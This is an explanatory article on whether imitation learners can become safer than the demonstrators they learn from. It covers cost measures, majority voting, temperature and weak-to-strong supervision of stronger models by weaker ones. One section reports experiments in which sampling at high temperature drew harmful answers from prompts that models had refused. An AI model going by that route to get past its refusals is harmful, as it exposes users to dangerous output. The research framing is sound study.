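# When a learner can become safer than the demonstrators it learned from

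## What does it mean for a learner to be safer than its demonstrators?

Imitation learning trains a machine on records of how others have done a task. Engineers use it when rules for good behaviour are hard to write down, or when learning by trial and error would be slow or dangerous. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning safe behaviour from stored records, uses the example of ship navigation, where engineers cannot let a ship try unsafe manoeuvres in real waters but do have data from past voyages. Large language models start in much the same way, by learning to predict text that people have written.

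The records a machine learns from usually contain mistakes, because drivers speed, operators cut corners, and people post dangerous advice. A machine that copies these people can copy their mistakes too, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that treating such sources as perfect experts can produce unsafe behaviour. Machines do sometimes outdo everyone they learned from, but much of the evidence for this concerns skill, at chess for instance, which is different from safety.

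### The basic terms

A *demonstrator* is a person, program or model whose behaviour supplies the training data. The *learner* is the system trained on that data. Each follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a single drive from start to finish.

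*Cost* is a number assigned to unsafe steps and added up along a trajectory. If c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, the total for a trajectory τ is C(τ) = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … . The *safety budget* d is the largest total that still counts as safe. In some of the simulated tasks in Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which it breaks a speed limit and 0 otherwise. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. Someone has to choose the cost function and the budget, and if the cost function leaves out a hazard, a policy can run into it and still count as safe.

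The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a learner to predict the demonstrators' next action. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs, so the penalty is large wherever the learner gives a low probability to the demonstrator's action. The formula has no term for cost, so a hazardous action that is common in the data ends up with a high probability, just as a safe one would. A clone can also be worse than its demonstrators, because a small error can take it into a state they rarely visited, where it has little to copy and is likely to err again.

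### Why a higher reward is not greater safety

Training methods usually aim at *reward*, a number that measures success at the task. A policy's total reward over a run is its *return*. Reward doesn't account for cost unless the designer makes it do so, and *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can earn a high return while exceeding its cost limit. On nine simulated driving tasks, policies cloned from demonstrators chosen for high return scored 0.76 on a return scale from 0 to 1, the best of the ten methods compared. But their average cost was 1.68 against a limit of 1, and they stayed within the limit on only one of the nine tasks. A method that kept the learner close to a set of safe demonstrations scored only 0.33 but stayed within the limit on all nine.

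Imitating a cautious demonstrator does not guarantee safety either. In the same work, an operator drove a mobile robot around obstacles by joystick, making some fast, risky runs and some slow, careful ones. A clone of the careful runs took 36 seconds to reach the goal, more than twice as long as the other policies, and still spent 3.8% of its time too close to an obstacle. Seo and colleagues' method imitates the fast runs but tries to stay within the behaviour found in the careful ones. It took about 17 seconds and had no violations in ten trials. Ten trials is a small sample, though, since a policy with a one-in-four chance of a violation per trial would still have none in ten trials more than 5% of the time.

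The opposite mistake is to treat low cost as success. A policy can lower its cost by no longer doing the task, as a parked car avoids collisions by not driving. Tetteh and Fleming therefore report return alongside cost.

Most of the literature on learners that outperform their demonstrators measures reward rather than safety. The mathematical results often apply to safety as well, because a reward can be defined as the negative of a cost, but the experimental results do not. For example, training a program to play better chess than the players it learned from does not show that a learner can cause fewer collisions than its demonstrators.

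### A robot with two stages to cross

The remaining distinctions are easier to see in a small example where a robot must cross two stages, S and then M. At each stage it takes either a safe route, with a penalty of 0, or a hazardous route, with a penalty of 1. Demonstrator A takes the safe route at S and the hazardous one at M. Demonstrator B does the reverse. Every trajectory in the data therefore has a total penalty of 1.

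Now suppose a learner clones a dataset with equal numbers of trajectories from A and B. At both S and M, half of the recorded actions are safe and half are hazardous, so the clone picks each kind with probability 50%. If the clone cannot observe at M which route it took at S, its choice at M is independent of its choice at S. Its total cost is then 0 with probability 25%, 1 with probability 50% and 2 with probability 25%.

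### Safer than which demonstrator?

The demonstrators' average is the easiest standard to beat, but it can be a poor one. If three drivers have danger scores of 0, 0 and 30, their average is 10. A learner that scores 5 beats that average but is more dangerous than two of the three drivers.

A perfect clone of the pooled data only matches the demonstrators' average expected cost. Picking a demonstrator at random and following them to the end also has that expected cost. This requires the robot to remember whom it is following, but Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, cite a standard result that memoryless policies can match the expected totals of any policy with memory. The perfect clone is a memoryless policy that matches the expected totals of this random choice. In the two-stage example, its expected cost is 1, the same as A's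 and B's.

A more demanding comparison is with the best single demonstrator, which is what "safer than its demonstrators" ordinarily means. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to reward: a model transcends its experts when its expected reward is higher than that of the best expert. A learner can also be compared with individual demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) compares a learner with the average return of the recorded trajectories and, separately, with the best one. Matching the best demonstration can be harder than beating the best demonstrator, because a careless driver may have one spotless run by luck, and a learner could be safer than every driver without matching that run on average.

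The hardest standard to meet is matching the best demonstrator in each state. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proposes this standard for cases where different demonstrators are good at different things. In one of its examples, two demonstrators each earn a reward of 1/2, while switching between them once earns 3/4 and switching twice earns the maximum of 1.

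"Best in each state" can be defined in more than one way. Under one definition that Cheng and colleagues consider, the learner follows whichever demonstrator would do best from the current state to the end. In the robot example, A and B tie at S because both go on to a total cost of 1, and a learner that broke the tie in favour of B would take the hazardous route. Cheng and colleagues prefer to score each action by adding its cost to the lowest cost that any demonstrator could achieve from the state that follows. B can achieve 0 from M onwards, so at S the safe route scores 0 and the hazardous route scores 1. By this standard the robot's target is a total cost of 0, which no demonstrator achieved.

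### Safer by which measure?

Safety researchers most often use *expected cost*, the average of C(τ) over many runs. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) and Seo and colleagues, for example, both use mean cost to judge whether a policy is within budget. Expected cost is convenient to optimise because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, but it doesn't show how cost is distributed across runs. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, even though one run in ten has a cost four times that budget.

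The *chance of exceeding the budget*, the probability that C(τ) is greater than d, catches this case. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a related measure, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A very low expected count therefore guarantees a low probability of entering an unsafe state. However, the same expected count can come with very different probabilities. A robot that clips one hazard on every run and a robot that gets stuck in a hazard for 100 steps on one run in a hundred both average one unsafe step per run, but the chance of an unsafe run is 100% for the first and 1% for the second. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a limit on the probability of collision is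 not equivalent to a limit on expected cost.

The *worst case* is the highest total cost that a policy has a nonzero chance of incurring. To guarantee that the worst case is safe, the cost must stay within budget with probability 1. Testing cannot establish this, because a finite number of runs may miss a rare disaster. As a measurable compromise, Tetteh and Fleming use the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. They tested five standard methods that learn by trial and error under a cost limit, across three simulated navigation tasks, and found that the worst 10% of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their mean cost was enough to reveal the problem. But one policy had a mean cost of 19, under the budget of 25, while its worst 10% of runs averaged 139.

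For the two-stage robot, the choice of measure and budget decides the answer:

| Policy | Expected cost | Chance of exceeding a budget of 0 | Chance of exceeding a budget of 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Demonstrator B | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Clone of the even mixture | 1 | 75% | 25% | 2 |

Measured by expected cost, the clone is as safe as A and B. If only a run without any cost counts as safe, the clone is safer than both, because a quarter of its runs meet that standard and none of theirs do. If a cost of 1 is tolerable but a cost of 2 is disastrous, only the clone is dangerous, because A and B never incur a cost of 2.

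The wrecks happen because the clone has no memory. If it had remembered taking the hazardous route at S, it would have taken the safe route at M, as B did. Castellano and colleagues prove that memoryless policies, which work well for expected totals, are not sufficient when a cost limit must hold on every run. They include the remaining budget in the state so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down.

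### What could supply the missing safety

Better cloning will not bring the robot's expected cost below 1, because the problem lies in the data. Suppose the learner does not know whether the left or right route is safe. If left is safe at both stages, A goes left then right, and B goes right then left. If right is safe at both stages, A goes right then left, and B goes left then right. The pooled data are identical in both cases. A learner that always went left would choose the safe route at both stages in the first case and at neither stage in the second. To tell the cases apart, the learner needs information beyond these recorded actions.

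A learner might become safer than its demonstrators if their errors follow certain patterns. If mistakes are rare and fall in different places, the most common action in each state will tend to be the safe one. It also helps if demonstrators act mostly in situations they understand. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies both patterns, but it measures the accuracy of answers, not safety. It also studies how a learner's prior knowledge can let it generalise to cases that none of its sources could handle. For example, a robot that could already recognise a sheer drop would not need demonstrations from A or B to avoid it.

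Cost labels are more direct. If the data record which steps incurred a cost, the learner can tell A's good half from its bad half and can join the good halves. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) uses fixed data of this kind, with separate reward and safety signals. Its guarantee holds only if the data sufficiently cover what a good policy would do.

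Rankings are easier to supply, because the ranker only has to judge that one trajectory is better than another. Brown and colleagues point out that rankings also provide information about what not to do, as well as what to do. Here, ranking A against B would be useless because their costs are equal, but ranking the clone's own runs would be informative because their costs are 0, 1 or 2.

Finally, someone can remove the unsafe examples from the data before training. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, across 38 datasets, policies cloned from all the data earned high rewards but broke the cost limit on most tasks, while policies cloned from only the safe trajectories stayed within it on every task. Those datasets contained safe trajectories to keep. With A and B, a filter on whole trajectories would discard everything if the cost limit were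 0 and keep everything if it were 1, so the filter would have to judge individual steps instead.

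## Can copying many imperfect demonstrators cancel their mistakes?

A learner that copies a group of demonstrators perfectly makes each mistake as often as they do on average. A learner can do better by taking the most common action in each state, which removes mistakes that only a minority makes. But if most demonstrators make the same mistake in a state, the learner will make it every time, so the result depends on whether demonstrators tend to err in the same places.

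### Why a perfect copy is only average

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for single decisions, a perfect copy of pooled demonstrators cannot have a higher expected reward than the best demonstrator, even with unlimited data (Proposition 1). Suppose that k demonstrators supply outputs for a set of inputs, and that each is equally likely to have supplied the output for any given input. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that demonstrator i gives output y for input x, the learner that best predicts the pooled data is the plain average, f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x). Its expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If reward measures safety, the copy therefore cannot be safer on average than the safest demonstrator. The proposition does not cover imperfect copying, which can help, as when a strong student does not pick up a weak teacher's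 errors.

In a sequence of decisions, actions also determine which states come next. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) notes that averaging the demonstrators' action probabilities in each state therefore generally produces a policy whose expected reward and cost differ from the demonstrators' averages. The quantity to average is the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), the share of a policy's steps spent in state s taking action a. Over runs of T steps, expected cost is T × Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost.

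*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that following one randomly chosen demonstrator through each run visits states at the average of the demonstrators' rates. The memoryless policy that matches this chooses each action in proportion to its share of the average occupancy measure ρ̄ in that state: π(a|s) = ρ̄(s, a) / Σ ρ̄(s, a′), summing over all actions a′. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) cites a theorem that no other memoryless policy has this occupancy measure. Behaviour cloning on the pooled data learns these fractions, so a perfect clone reproduces the average occupancy measure and therefore the average expected cost.

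In the two-stage robot example, the pooled data contain four state-action pairs, each with a share of 1/4. Two of them have a cost of 1, so the clone's expected cost over two steps is 2 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. With limited data, the clone's expected cost only approximates this value. A bound in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) implies that, with N equally weighted trajectories, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

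### Turning the copy into a vote

The clone outputs a probability for each action, and engineers usually adjust these probabilities with a *temperature* τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a majority vote among the demonstrators. If 70% of the demonstrators brake at a junction, the clone fails to brake 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and almost never near 0.

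Their Proposition 2 shows that the learner beats the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if a learner that always takes the most probable output also beats that demonstrator. The result therefore depends on whether the most probable output is a good one, and two further propositions describe cases where it is.

Proposition 3 concerns a single demonstrator who gives the best output some of the time and a random output otherwise. Suppose there are ten possible outputs and the demonstrator picks at random 90% of the time. The best output still turns up 19% of the time, 10% on purpose and 9% by luck, while each of the others turns up 9% of the time. A learner that always gives the most common output therefore makes no mistakes, even though it learned from only one demonstrator.

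Proposition 4 covers demonstrators with different strengths. Suppose ten demonstrators each know the best output for a different tenth of the inputs and pick at random on the rest. For any input, one of them knows the answer and nine are guessing, so the best output again makes up 19% of the data and each of the others 9%. The vote is right on every input, although each demonstrator is right only 19% of the time. This works only because the nine spread their guesses evenly. If each of them chose one particular wrong output 22% of the time, and the right one still 10%, the wrong output would make up 19.8% of the data and win the vote.

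The same effect can make the robot safer. Suppose there are three stages and three demonstrators, each of whom takes the hazardous route at a different stage. Every demonstrator has a total cost of 1, and so does the clone on average. But at each stage two of the three recorded actions are safe, so a learner that follows the majority has a cost of 0. It matches the best demonstrator in each state without estimating the value of anyone's choices. With only A and B, the vote is tied at both stages, so lowering the temperature changes nothing.

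These propositions assume that every input has some chance of appearing in the training data and that all the demonstrators face the same inputs. In practice, if the data contains no demonstrations for a state, there are no votes to count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their chess experiment, where most positions after about move 15 are unique. The model therefore has to pool votes across positions it represents as similar, and the propositions do not guarantee that it pools the right ones.

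### Chess models that beat their sources

For that experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on about one billion human games from the chess site Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the next character of the written game record, without being given the board or the rules. The team then rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

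With the temperature close to 0, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players it learned from were too alike. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not explained by random slips. Consistent with this, they found that players' moves varied less in the data with higher caps, though they could measure this only in positions that came up often. Another possible explanation is that such a small model can learn only so much without seeing a board, since the two successful models stopped near the same rating.

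The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on an average move, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders. Accidents are often occasional blunders too, but the experiment measured only skill.

An earlier chess project shows that voting can fail to remove mistakes that many players share. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players at one level. Every network plays better than the players it learned from, which the team compares to playing a committee whose members average out their individual mistakes. But when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen open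 to capture, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. A vote will repeat the blunder in those positions because it is the most popular choice.

### Demonstrators who know different things

Abreu and colleagues call this averaging out of errors *skill denoising* and distinguish it from two other ways a learner can outperform its demonstrators. In *skill selection*, different demonstrators are expert in different areas and supply more of the data in their own areas. In *skill generalisation*, the learner combines knowledge from several demonstrators to handle cases that none of them could.

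They tested all three with a network of invented facts, which could not have appeared in a language model's earlier training data. For denoising, they simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1. The most probable answer was usually correct because the experts' false beliefs were random. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 held many different false beliefs.

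Skill selection can work even without a vote, because it drops the assumption in Proposition 1 that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given output. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a learner can beat both only if

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where rₓ(a) is expert a's expected reward on input x and g(a|x) is the probability that a supplied the output for x. In other words, the better expert on a topic must tend to be the one who supplies more of the data on it. In their experiments, even experts who knew only 1% of the facts could produce a model with near-perfect accuracy, provided that there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

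Suppose two harbour pilots each handle ships safely at home but make an unsafe manoeuvre half the time in the other's harbour. If the home pilot supplies 90% of the records for each harbour, a clone trained on them is unsafe 5% of the time. Either pilot working equally in both harbours would be unsafe 25% of the time. The clone is no safer than the records, which also have a 5% unsafe rate, but it is safer than either pilot because most of the records come from pilots working in their home harbours.

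Driving may show the opposite pattern. Careful drivers rarely enter an icy bend at speed, so most of the data on how to handle that situation would come from reckless drivers. If reckless drivers also handle it worse, the learner would be learning mostly from the less skilled group.

When the data do not favour the right demonstrators, a learner can try to identify them. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) jointly learns a single policy and an estimate of how expert each demonstrator is in each state. The policy can outperform the best demonstrator, and the method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess. As with the chess models, performance was measured by reward.

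Skill generalisation was harder. Abreu and colleagues asked the model questions that required combining two facts from different experts, where no expert knew both. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

### When demonstrators share a mistake

To calculate the effect of shared mistakes, suppose for simplicity that each state offers one safe action and one unsafe action. Suppose also that 30% of demonstrators act unsafely in most states, but 60% do in some treacherous states. The table gives the share of all actions that are unsafe at different temperatures.

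| Temperature | Treacherous states are 5% of the total | Treacherous states are half of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 31.5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 18.2% | 42.4% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 43.4% |
| Near 0 (majority choice) | 5% | 50% |

Majority choice is safer than copying when treacherous states make up less than 3/7 (about 43%) of the total, and more harmful above that. When treacherous states are few, it removes most of the danger, and the learner is safer than every demonstrator whose own unsafe rate is above 5%. When there are many, a moderate temperature is slightly better than either majority choice or copying.

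Even a weak tendency to err together is enough to reach that point. If demonstrators err independently within each state, the correlation between two demonstrators' errors is only about 0.09 even when half the states are treacherous. Adding more demonstrators cannot fix this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) considers N voters who are each right with probability p and whose results have an average correlation r, and gives the variance of the share who are right as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. As N grows, this variance shrinks towards 0 when r is 0, but levels off at p(1 − p)r when r is positive. That limit equals the variance for 1/r independent voters, so at a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited number of voters has the same variance as ten independent ones.

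The number of records still matters, because the majority in a small sample can differ from the true majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from the case where the true majority is wrong. In a state where 30% of demonstrators act unsafely, a vote among three of them is unsafe 22% of the time, and a vote among eleven is unsafe 8% of the time. In a treacherous state, where most demonstrators act unsafely, the chance of an unsafe vote rises from 65% with three demonstrators to 75% with eleven, so extra data make the learner more dangerous.

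With enough data, majority choice is certain to fail in every treacherous state, while a copy would act safely on 40% of its visits. This matters most if mistakes also do the most damage in those states. Suppose an unsafe action does 100 units of harm in a treacherous state and 1 elsewhere, and treacherous states are 5% of the total. Majority choice then cuts the number of unsafe actions by more than four-fifths but raises the average harm per step from about 3.3 to 5. However, a failure that happens every time is easier to find in testing than an intermittent one.

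The table also assumes that all the unsafe demonstrators do the same thing. If the 60% split evenly among three different unsafe actions, each gets 20% and the safe action wins with 40%. But if those three actions begin with the same first step, that step gets 60% and the learner takes it. Temperature works on one step at a time, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from favouring the most probable whole sequences. Working step by step tends to favour a step with many unlikely continuations over a step with one likely continuation. A vote can therefore lead the learner into a situation where the demonstrators who took the first step disagree about what to do next.

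*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models' mistakes are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and models from the same developer. This makes the mistakes less likely to cancel when other models train on these models' outputs, which is increasingly common.

Choosing voters who differ helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest drop in wrong answers was 4.3 per 100 questions, on a benchmark where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered because no answer won a majority. A robot could similarly stop when the vote is split.

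### Tests on harmful requests

Some later experiments do measure safety, by counting how often language models refuse harmful requests. The models had already received safety training, so the experiments compare different ways of using a model and don't compare the models with the original demonstrators.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) retested prompts that a model refused when it always chose the most probable next word, this time sampling at a temperature of 2. Across seven models, an average of 91.9% of the refusals remained. In ten tries, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Random sampling therefore brings back behaviour that always choosing the most probable word suppresses. These figures are hard to apply to ordinary copying, because a temperature of 2 is more random than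 a plain copy and the comparison used only prompts that the model already refused at low temperature. A low temperature gives no protection on harmful prompts where the most probable response is to comply.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained models on their own votes. For each prompt, a model produced 64 answers, and training rewarded those that matched the most common one. The prompts mixed maths problems with harmful requests. Across five models and three sets of requests, the share of harmful answers fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, in one case from 36% to 2%. Of the other two, one showed no change and one rose from 82% to 94%, having started with mostly harmful answers.

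But a harmful majority did not always win. One model went from 74% harmful answers to none. Khattar and colleagues explain that the vote compared only the endings of answers. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win even when outnumbered.

The training that made the models safer also made them worse at maths. In all 15 combinations, their accuracy was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after the same training without the harmful requests, and some models had begun to reuse stock answers whatever the problem. Voting did not always push the models towards refusal. When the team mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose in all three models they tested, apparently because training had rewarded compliance.

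## When does a stronger student correct a weaker teacher?

A vote cannot remove a mistake that most demonstrators share, because it uses only their actions. A learner that already knows something about the task may do better. Suppose a language model has read widely about medicines, and a weaker model gives it a list of drug combinations labelled safe or dangerous. The stronger model may recognise what the labels are about and then judge new combinations more accurately than the weaker model could. Researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalisation* when a capable model (the *student*) is trained on the labels of a weaker model (the *teacher*, which acts as the demonstrator) and makes fewer errors than the teacher.

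### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. They used small language models as stand-ins for the people. They first trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

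(student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy),

where the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense, students almost always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. Results were weakest for predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is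 the closest of the three to safety, because developers use such predictors, called *reward models*, to shape how chatbots behave.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of the gap. These students must have copied some errors, because they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

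Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the term reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it would also entrench a confident mistake about what is safe.

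### Why disagreement can mean improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to its *misfit*, the amount by which it still disagrees with the teacher's labels after training. Their result has the form

student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + remainder.

If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and the remainder is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.20. If the remainder were 0.15, the bound would be 0.33, which is above the teacher's error and so doesn't guarantee that the student improves on the teacher.

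Suppose two differently worded requests are equally dangerous, and both deserve a danger score of 8. The teacher gives them 10 and 4. The student treats the requests as equivalent, so it must give them the same score, and the closest fit to the teacher's scores is 7. Measured as average squared differences, the teacher's error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10, the misfit between student and teacher is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9, and the student's error is 1. The misfit arises, and the student improves on the teacher, because the student cannot reproduce the teacher's inconsistency. If the teacher had scored both requests 5, the student would have matched those scores exactly, with no misfit and no improvement.

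The original proof treats the student as the closest point to the teacher within the set of functions that the student can learn. It then applies a version of Pythagoras's theorem, which requires some assumptions:

- The set must be convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions the student could learn is also one it could learn. This holds if training adjusts only the network's last linear layer.
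- The correct function must be in the set. If it is only nearby, at a distance ε, the remainder grows in proportion to √ε.
- The student must find the best fit to the teacher across all inputs. With n labelled examples it finds only an approximation, and this part of the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) drop the first two assumptions by averaging over the different teachers and students that training could produce by chance. Their remainder is small when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. The student should therefore learn what those teachers have in common and ignore the quirks of the one it had. As with majority voting, a mistake common to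 all those teachers survives. Disagreement with the teacher is not valuable in itself, because a student that answers at random disagrees a great deal but also has a large remainder.

A student can have a lower average squared error than its teacher and still make less safe decisions. Suppose three wordings of a request each deserve a score of 8, and a system blocks anything scoring 5 or more. The teacher gives them 6, 6 and 0, so it misses one. The student gives all three the teacher's average, 4. Its average squared error is 16 against the teacher's 24, exactly as the bound predicts, but it lets all three requests through.

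### Mistakes that are easy to copy

The bound suggests that a student improves most when it finds the teacher's mistakes hard to fit. Burns and colleagues tested the opposite extreme by stating the teacher's verdict in every prompt, so that the student could simply copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. When training included the added confidence term, the same change to the prompts reduced it from about 80% to under 5%.

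They also made artificial labels that were as accurate as the teacher's but wrong on different examples. When the errors were random, a student could become substantially more accurate than its labels. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students quickly learned to repeat them. So a teacher's error rate alone doesn't predict how safe its student will be. A reviewer who approves dangerous requests at random may do less lasting harm than one who approves the same number because they use technical language, since a student can easily learn to treat technical language as a sign of safety.

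Human teachers' mistakes may be especially easy for a student model to imitate, because language models learn to predict what people write. The large models in the 2023 experiments had no similar training in predicting small models, and Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore look better than they would with human supervisors.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's error can differ from its teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement, so it also reduces how much the student can improve on its teacher. They tested this by having models pick the less harmful of two chatbot responses. As training went on, students' accuracy fell towards their teachers'. The largest GPT-2 model fell below its teacher, the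 smallest GPT-2 model, which was right 90.95% of the time.

Theoretical work on simpler models has found other ways for the effect to fail:

- *Too many labels.* In linear regression, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student beats its teacher only when the number of labels is in a middle range. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it learns the teacher's noise. In this setting the student is no more capable than the teacher, so superior ability is not always necessary.
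- *A blind spot in the teacher.* *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that whatever the teacher cannot represent puts a ceiling on the student, which discards things it could have learned in order to match the labels. For example, if a teacher cannot read Finnish and labels every Finnish threat as harmless, its student may learn to ignore Finnish threats that it understands perfectly well.
- *The wrong kind of task.* Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks. In the best case the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with a tenth of the error produces a student with a hundredth. For other targets and training lengths, the gain is smaller or disappears.

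One remedy is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct, then trains the student only on the most trusted labels. The separate network needs some correctly labelled examples, so this method works only where someone can check part of the teacher's work.

### What the teacher and student each know

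Burns and colleagues attributed the improvement to the labels bringing out knowledge the student already had. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the student also gains new knowledge from the teacher. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, and their teachers, already trained on each task, scored 79.2%. After learning from these teachers, the students reached 82.5%. Training on correct labels would have taken them to 86.3%.

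To separate the two effects, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the teacher or a student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. When only the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained by the teacher was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided most of the teacher's mistakes that it was capable of avoiding. When only the teacher was right, the teacher-trained student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the researchers conclude that students also acquire knowledge from their teachers.

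If so, students should gain more from teachers that make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured how much more often two models gave the same answer than expected from their accuracy alone. Students gained less when they were more similar to their teachers by this measure, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after accounting for differences in accuracy. The team did not experimentally vary how similar the models were, so the study does not prove that differences cause the gains.

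*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) models mathematically how a student can combine its own knowledge with its teacher's. The teacher has learned an easy, specialised skill, and the student already has a harder, general one from its earlier training. Training on the teacher's labels can add the specialised skill, but too much of this training can make the student lose the general one. In a factory, for example, a small teacher model might be trained on the site's safety rules and a large student model on chemistry. A student with both skills could spot a dangerous mixture that breaks no written rule.

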